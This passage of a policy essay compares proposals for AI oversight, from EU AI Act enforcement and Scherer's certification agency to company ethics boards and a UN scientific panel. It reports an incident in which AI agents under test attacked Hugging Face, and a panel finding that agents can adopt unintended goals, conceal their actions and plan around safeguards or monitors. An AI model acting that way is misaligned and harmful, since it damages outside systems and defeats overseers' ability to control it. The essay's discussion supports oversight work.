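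The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission is still studying the companies' replies. It does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under the new powers.

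The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development on a model before its release. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover them. The exemption does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, but legislators wrote that exception with planned trials in mind, and nobody planned for these agents to attack outside computers. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the incidents might show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. That argument would be easier to make about a model already on sale in the EU, because its developer has a continuing duty to assess its risks.

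A harmonised standard would not have removed this problem. Legislators exempted work done before release to protect research, and in 2023 few of them expected a model under test to attack another company. If the Commission or a court reads the exemption broadly, the Act will not cover one of the most serious AI incidents so far. This supports the view that early laws contain bad guesses, although legislators would not have learned of the danger from any engineering standard in 2023 either.

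The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that about 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety earlier in 2026. In November, Russell and several campaign groups asked EU leaders in an open letter to ensure that the Commission uses all of its powers. They noted that the strictest duties depend largely on what developers say about themselves. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to check such claims, for example on training computation and test results.

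### Whether the delay counts against law first

The delay supports one argument for writing standards first. A requirement such as "appropriate accuracy" is hard to obey or enforce until someone defines how to measure it. Congress made the mistake of imposing this kind of requirement when it mandated boiler inspections in 1838. If the EU had kept the original date, companies would have spent money on guesses that the eventual standards might contradict, and small firms would have been least able to afford it.

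The EU postponed only the part of the Act that depended most on unfinished standards. The first bans applied on time in February 2025, as did the duties for general models that August. Both took effect without finished standards, which suggests that passing the law first was not in itself the mistake. Companies could mostly recognise the banned conduct without a technical test. For general models, the EU had a code with less legal force than standards, and developers could propose other ways to comply.

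Waiting for standards before passing a law can also delay the standards. The United States still has no federal driving test for self-driving cars, and companies had little reason to agree on one while no law required them to pass it. The EU's standards bodies were slow even with a law and a deadline. Without these, companies would have had less reason to send their engineers to standards meetings.

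Engineers also cannot settle every question before legislators act. Britain could draw on engineering standards for vehicle safety, but Parliament still had to decide how safely self-driving cars must drive, and it chose the standard of a careful and competent driver. Engineers can measure how often a hiring tool rejects qualified women, but what rate is too high is a political decision. CEN and CENELEC were slow partly because the Act left some of these political decisions to them.

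The delay is therefore better evidence against making a law depend on unfinished standards than against passing the law first. Massachusetts avoided the problem by giving its boiler board the power to issue binding rules. The EU had a similar option, since the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver. These carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but the Commission did not have them ready by August 2026. The new dates are fixed, so if the harmonised standards are late again, the Commission will need common specifications by 2 December 2027, or companies will face the same vague requirements that led to the first postponement.

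## Proposals for AI oversight committees

Legislators cannot settle every technical question in a statute, so others must decide matters like how accurate a hiring tool must be or whether a model is ready for release. Such decisions have gone to a board in Massachusetts, whose boiler rules had the force of law, and go to senior officials at the Pentagon. Since 2015, lawyers, computer scientists and diplomats have proposed AI oversight committees, standing groups that would review AI systems, advise on them or decide whether to approve them. The proposals differ most in how much information members could access and whether they could block a system.

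### Scherer's certification agency

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the lawyer Matthew Scherer (2016) made the most detailed proposal. He wanted Congress to pass an Artificial Intelligence Development Act and create an independent agency. The president would appoint the agency's board of governors, with the approval of Congress. Decision-makers on the board and among the staff who review applications would need education or experience in AI. The board would write the rules, including the definition of AI. Congress would have to ratify that definition because it would set the limits of the agency's authority.

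Developers could ask the agency to certify a system as safe. They would have to hand over the complete source code, their test results, a description of the hardware and software used in testing, and anything else relevant to safety. The agency would run its own tests. It could limit a certificate to certain settings, such as road vehicles but not aircraft, and would give new versions a shorter review, much as American drug regulators do for generic drugs.

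The agency could not ban anything. A company could sell an uncertified system, but it would face strict liability, so an injured person would have to prove only that the system caused the harm. Liability would be joint and several, so the victim could collect the full amount from any company that had developed, sold or operated the system. The makers and sellers of a certified system would pay only if the victim proved they had been negligent.

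Suppose a delivery robot's software classifies a woman's walking frame as an empty shopping trolley, and the robot knocks her down on a pavement and breaks her hip. Her losses come to $400,000. One company wrote the software, another built the robot, and a supermarket chain operates it.

If the robot has a certificate, the claimant must prove negligence, perhaps by showing that the developer never tested the software on people with walking frames. If the developer tested carefully but missed the fault, she gets nothing. If she succeeds, the agency must publish a report on the case, like those the NTSB writes after air accidents. If all the companies are insolvent, she can claim from a fund that the agency runs.

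If the robot has no certificate, she can recover the whole $400,000 from the supermarket chain without proving that anyone was careless. The chain can then sue the other two companies for their shares. If a court put 70 percent of the responsibility on the developer, 20 percent on the manufacturer and 10 percent on the chain, the chain would get back $360,000. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the chain might get back only the manufacturer's $80,000. Supermarkets would therefore have a good reason to ask for a certificate before buying robots.

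The companies might also disagree about whether the certificate still applied. If the manufacturer had raised the robot's top speed after certification, a judge would hold a pretrial hearing to find out when the robot stopped matching the certified version. The developer would keep its protection, while the manufacturer and the chain would face strict liability.

A certificate could save companies a lot of money. If robots caused ten such injuries a year and only two victims could prove negligence, the companies' liability would fall from $4 million to $800,000. The other eight victims would bear the remaining $3.2 million themselves, because the agency's fund pays only people who have won their cases. The arrangement is fair to the public only if the agency's reviews prevent enough accidents to make up for these losses.

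Even strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it owns. Scherer accepted that the government might need an approval system like the one for drugs if AI poses a catastrophic risk. For general models, the agency would need the weights as well as the source code.

Scherer's proposed rules for testing remain relevant. Developers would be strictly liable for harm from tests of uncertified systems unless they ran the tests in a closed environment, and Scherer suggested that the agency might forbid tests on networked computers. Under such a liability rule, OpenAI would have had to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face or accept strict liability for the damage.

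### A coordinating committee without legal power

Gary Marchant, the law professor who favours soft law, and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist then at Yale, proposed that each new technology have its own committee to coordinate existing bodies. In *Coordinating Technology Governance*, a 2015 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, they suggested AI and robotics as one of the first trials.

The committee would keep track of every law, standard and voluntary code for its technology, and look for gaps and contradictions. For drones, it might notice that the Federal Aviation Administration deals with collisions but not with drones filming through bedroom windows. It would then bring drone makers, privacy groups and legislators together to find a remedy. It would have to look for a voluntary solution first and recommend legislation only if nothing else would work.

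Marchant and Wallach suggested that a respected figure, such as a retired general or business leader, might set up an AI oversight committee. A steering group would include officials, companies, campaigners, scientists and members of the public. The committee would rely on published research and whatever companies chose to share. It could not block a product, but it could warn an industry that if companies did not adopt a voluntary code, the committee would recommend a more bureaucratic law.

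AI oversight committees can be hard to fund. The International Council on Nanotechnology, an earlier body, got most of its money from companies, which each paid $50,000 a year, and some campaign groups were reluctant to join. Marchant and Wallach preferred public or foundation money, or a mix of government and industry money like that of the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and car makers fund.

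Wallach and Marchant (2018) argued in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* that other institutions could enforce the codes of a committee with no legal power, which companies could otherwise ignore. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks a public promise to follow a code, since that deceives customers. Courts can treat a widely accepted code as evidence of what a careful company would do. Insurers can refuse to cover companies that don't follow the code, and governments can refuse to buy from them.

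These methods work best on companies that need insurance, government contracts or a good reputation. They work less well on a company that never signs the code, because it has broken no promise. California has since used a law against deception to sue OpenAI, much as Wallach and Marchant suggested the Federal Trade Commission could do.

### A commission on jobs and programs that supervise AI

Amitai and Oren Etzioni opposed general limits on AI research but wanted a national commission on jobs. In their essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, they proposed that a nonpartisan body such as the Congressional Research Service first review the evidence on whether AI was destroying more jobs than it created. If the review showed that major action was needed, the president would appoint a Cyber Age Commission of business and labour leaders, AI experts, and former officials from both parties.

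The Etzionis' proposed commission would hold public hearings and compare responses such as retraining, a basic income and a shorter working week. It could only advise Congress and the White House, and its instructions would rule out slowing the technology down. The Etzionis compared it with the 9/11 Commission, which could compel witnesses to testify, but did not say whether theirs should have that power. The commission suits questions about income and work, which engineering tests cannot answer, but it would not help anyone decide whether a particular model is safe.

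For the machines themselves, the Etzionis wanted other programs to do the supervising. They argued that people cannot follow a system that keeps learning after its release, makes decisions in a fraction of a second and works in ways its own programmers do not understand. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, in *Communications of the ACM*, they described five kinds of "AI Guardians":

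- An interrogator investigates failures, such as a series of drone crashes.
- An auditor checks a system's decisions, such as the treatments that a hospital's software recommends.
- A monitor runs alongside a system. In a driverless car, it would stop the software from learning to speed by copying other drivers.
- An enforcer responds to repeated violations. If a military contractor ignored warnings about hackers, it could alert the contractor's clients or suspend its security clearance.
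- An ethics bot works out its owner's values from past behaviour and applies them to choices that the law leaves open, such as whether to drive slowly to save fuel.

An AI guardian could monitor far more than any committee and act much faster. For example, the Etzionis wanted autonomous weapons to have one that would call off an attack if a child ran into the target area. People would decide what the guardians enforced and keep an off switch for every system.

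The Etzionis themselves asked who would guard the guardians, and admitted that nobody could build a perfect system. In the R Street Institute's *Experts*, Etzioni relies on the off switch, while the researcher Watney suggests publishing the guardians' code so that everyone can check it. Publishing the code helps outsiders find mistakes, but also helps anyone trying to evade the guardians. An off switch can also reduce safety if the wrong person uses it. For example, Uber turned off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, a simple guardian, before the crash in Tempe.

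The Etzionis also argued that a guardian need not be as intelligent as the system it supervises, just as a circuit breaker is much simpler than the wiring it protects. However, an AI agent may adapt to its guardian, which wiring cannot do. After the attack on Hugging Face, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), doubted whether today's safeguards would work once AI agents could understand them and plan around them. A simple guardian is still useful for enforcing a fixed limit, such as a maximum speed, but it is much less reliable against a general agent that can look for a route its designers never considered.

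### Review boards for research

Universities already have committees that can stop research before it starts. In 1972, a news report revealed that US health officials had left hundreds of Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis for 40 years to study the disease. Congress responded in 1974 with a law that led to a national system of institutional review boards for research on people. A board has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one from outside the institution. It reads the research plan and consent forms, and can demand changes or refuse permission.

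Biologists have similar committees for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Scientists paused some of these experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar, California, the next year to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then issued guidelines, and institutions it funds for this work must have a biosafety committee with at least two outside members. The committee checks that the laboratory's containment matches the danger of the organism, and it must approve riskier experiments before they begin.

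Wallach and Marchant suggested that research institutions could set up similar committees for AI. Biosafety is the better model for testing AI agents, because the danger is that an agent escapes. A committee might let researchers test a weak model on an office computer, but allow tests of a skilled hacking agent only on machines without an internet connection.

Boards that review research on human subjects are less suited to AI. Under federal rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn, so they would protect volunteers who try out a chatbot but not people whom the chatbot might later harm. In 2020, Stanford began to address this gap by requiring applicants for certain AI grants to explain how their work might harm society and what they would do about it. The university released the money only after a faculty panel had finished its review. Michael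 Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that the panel had reviewed 41 proposals in its first year and that 58 percent of the researchers thought the process had influenced their project's design.

These committees get much of their power from research grants, which the leading AI companies do not need. Biologists faced the same problem when companies began to use recombinant DNA. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone working there, including private laboratories, and the city later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. A legislature could similarly make committee review compulsory for risky AI tests. Each committee would still work for the institution it supervised, so it would need outside members who could report to a regulator.

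### Google's council and later company committees

Google announced an outside council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019 and abolished it nine days later. The Advanced Technology External Advisory Council had eight members, including computer scientists, a philosopher, a former US diplomat and the head of a drone company. It was to meet four times that year and publish a summary of its discussions, but Google had not given it the power to block a product.

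More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one council member, Kay Coles James, head of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. The choice of a drone executive was also sensitive because employees had protested Google's work on a Pentagon drone project the year before. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google concluded that the council could not work as intended and ended it before its first meeting.

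Google chose the council's members without consulting its staff or the public, though it could defend its selection by arguing that a council should include people who disagree. It also did not explain what members could do if they objected to a product, and the council was easy to abolish because it had no duties.

The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police cameras, had more success at first. In June 2019, it advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022, most of the board opposed a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers, but Axon announced plans for such drones anyway after a school shooting in Texas. The board had no veto, but its members could embarrass the company by leaving. Nine of them resigned, and Axon paused the project.

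Some companies have since created bodies with stronger powers. Meta set up an Oversight Board in 2020, which it funds through a separate trust. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company. The members of Anthropic's trust own no shares in the company but can elect a majority of its directors. In 2024, OpenAI gave a committee of its board the power to delay model releases. In 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt releases, so OpenAI can no longer abolish the committee as easily as Google abolished its council.

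Even a committee with a veto depends on what employees tell it. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI has dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had reached dangerous levels of ability. Bilge writes for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI. OpenAI may have moved the work to other teams, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the committee still gets assessments from people independent of the product's developers.

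### Proposals for a global board

AI companies sell the same models in many countries, so several writers have proposed international bodies. The Global Solutions Initiative (2022) called for a global coordinating mechanism because AI's risks differ between applications, sectors and regions. The Etzionis used the same premise to argue against general regulation. The premise can support both conclusions, since varied risks are a reason to have varied rules and someone to compare them.

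Wallach and Marchant proposed a global version of their committee in 2018, with partner committees for countries or regions. It would identify good practices that poorer countries could adopt without developing their own. The Carnegie Council (2023) proposed a Global AI Observatory that would keep registries of harmful incidents, new and expected applications, the testing and update history of AI systems, and the origins of data, code and models. The Council also wanted a mechanism with limited enforcement powers to promote global standards, which might include a "technology passport" for AI systems.

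The incident registry would be the most useful part, because a regulator in Kenya could learn of a fault that had already appeared in Canada. However, companies would have to report their failures honestly, and many national laws do not yet require them to report anything.

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect the most powerful AI systems and require audits. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, also want governments to build on their experience with nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to lead the international body that inspects for chemical weapons.

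IAEA inspectors can enter nuclear plants because governments have signed treaties that allow it. The agency cannot shut a plant down, and it refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China each have a veto. AI models are harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can measure, because a developer can copy a model in minutes. Large data centres are easier to find, so an AI inspectorate would probably have to begin with them.

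In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly that is independent of governments and AI companies. Citizens' assemblies usually choose members of the public by lottery and let them question experts before they make recommendations. An assembly could consider how much risk people should accept, a question experts have no special right to decide. But it would need governments to carry out its decisions, and they may refuse.

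### The UN's scientific panel

The UN now has a global committee on AI, though its job is to assess evidence. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may have the same nationality or employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel covers only non-military AI, so it cannot advise the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

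More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The General Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's 40 choices on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American delegate calling the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian nominee had close links with Russian state institutions. The members elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

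The UN scientific panel writes an annual report and shorter briefs based on existing research. It can consult outside experts, but it has no right to see a company's records and cannot set rules or block anything. Its preliminary report, published on 1 July, raised the same evidence dilemma as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

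On 21 September, the panel published its first brief, about the attack on Hugging Face. It found that OpenAI's agents had a goal their developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them do so. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it concluded that governments now need to deal with AI agents as well as models, which means looking at the tools and access a company gives a model.

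The panel finished this brief about two months after the attack, partly because its findings do not need UN approval. Governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line, which is slower but makes it harder for them to reject the findings later. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies need both scientific independence and political support to keep their authority.

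The panel's independence is already in dispute. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties do not show that the brief is wrong, and the brief did not portray OpenAI favorably. But the panel can only persuade, so it would have little influence if governments stopped trusting it. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's mandate during the session that begins in September 2027.

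### One body for all AI or one for each sector

Supporters of sector committees point to the expertise of existing regulators. A medical regulator knows that nurses may ignore an alarm that goes off too often, which an AI agency might overlook. But few medical regulators know how a language model fails, and a dozen committees would have to compete for the same AI specialists. A central group of AI experts could work with each sector's regulator, much as British driving examiners and vehicle engineers are developing tests for self-driving cars together. This would work better than expecting either group to learn the other's job.

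A single agency might also be slow, because a cancer detector could wait in the same queue as a delivery robot. The shorter review Scherer proposes for new versions would help, but it might not keep up with developers who update their software every few weeks. Sector committees can work in parallel, but they lose that advantage when a fault in one general model affects all their sectors.

Industry can capture either kind of body, meaning that the regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A single AI agency would deal with banks, hospitals and car makers, so it would depend less on any one industry. But if AI developers did capture it, there might be no other regulator able to object. An AI agency would also recruit many of its experts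 from the companies it regulated. Outside evaluators could do some of the testing, but Congress is still debating whether they should need a licence.

Gaps between sectors, like the one the attack on Hugging Face exposed, are the best argument for a body that covers all AI. Marchant and Wallach's committee could point out such a gap but not close it. Opponents of a single agency reply that it would have gaps too, because someone must define AI and companies will try to stay outside the definition. Scherer proposed letting the agency revise the definition regularly, which would at least be quicker than passing a new statute each time.

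Sector regulators can often keep a product such as a medical device off the market, but none of them can stop a general model from being released to the public as a chatbot. An AI agency could, but if it wrongly refused a model, it would keep it from every hospital, school and business that might have used it safely. The agency could reduce the harm from such mistakes by approving models in stages or for limited uses, and companies could appeal refusals in court.

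Controlling releases would not prevent accidents during testing, so an agency would also need authority over how developers contain their most capable models before release.
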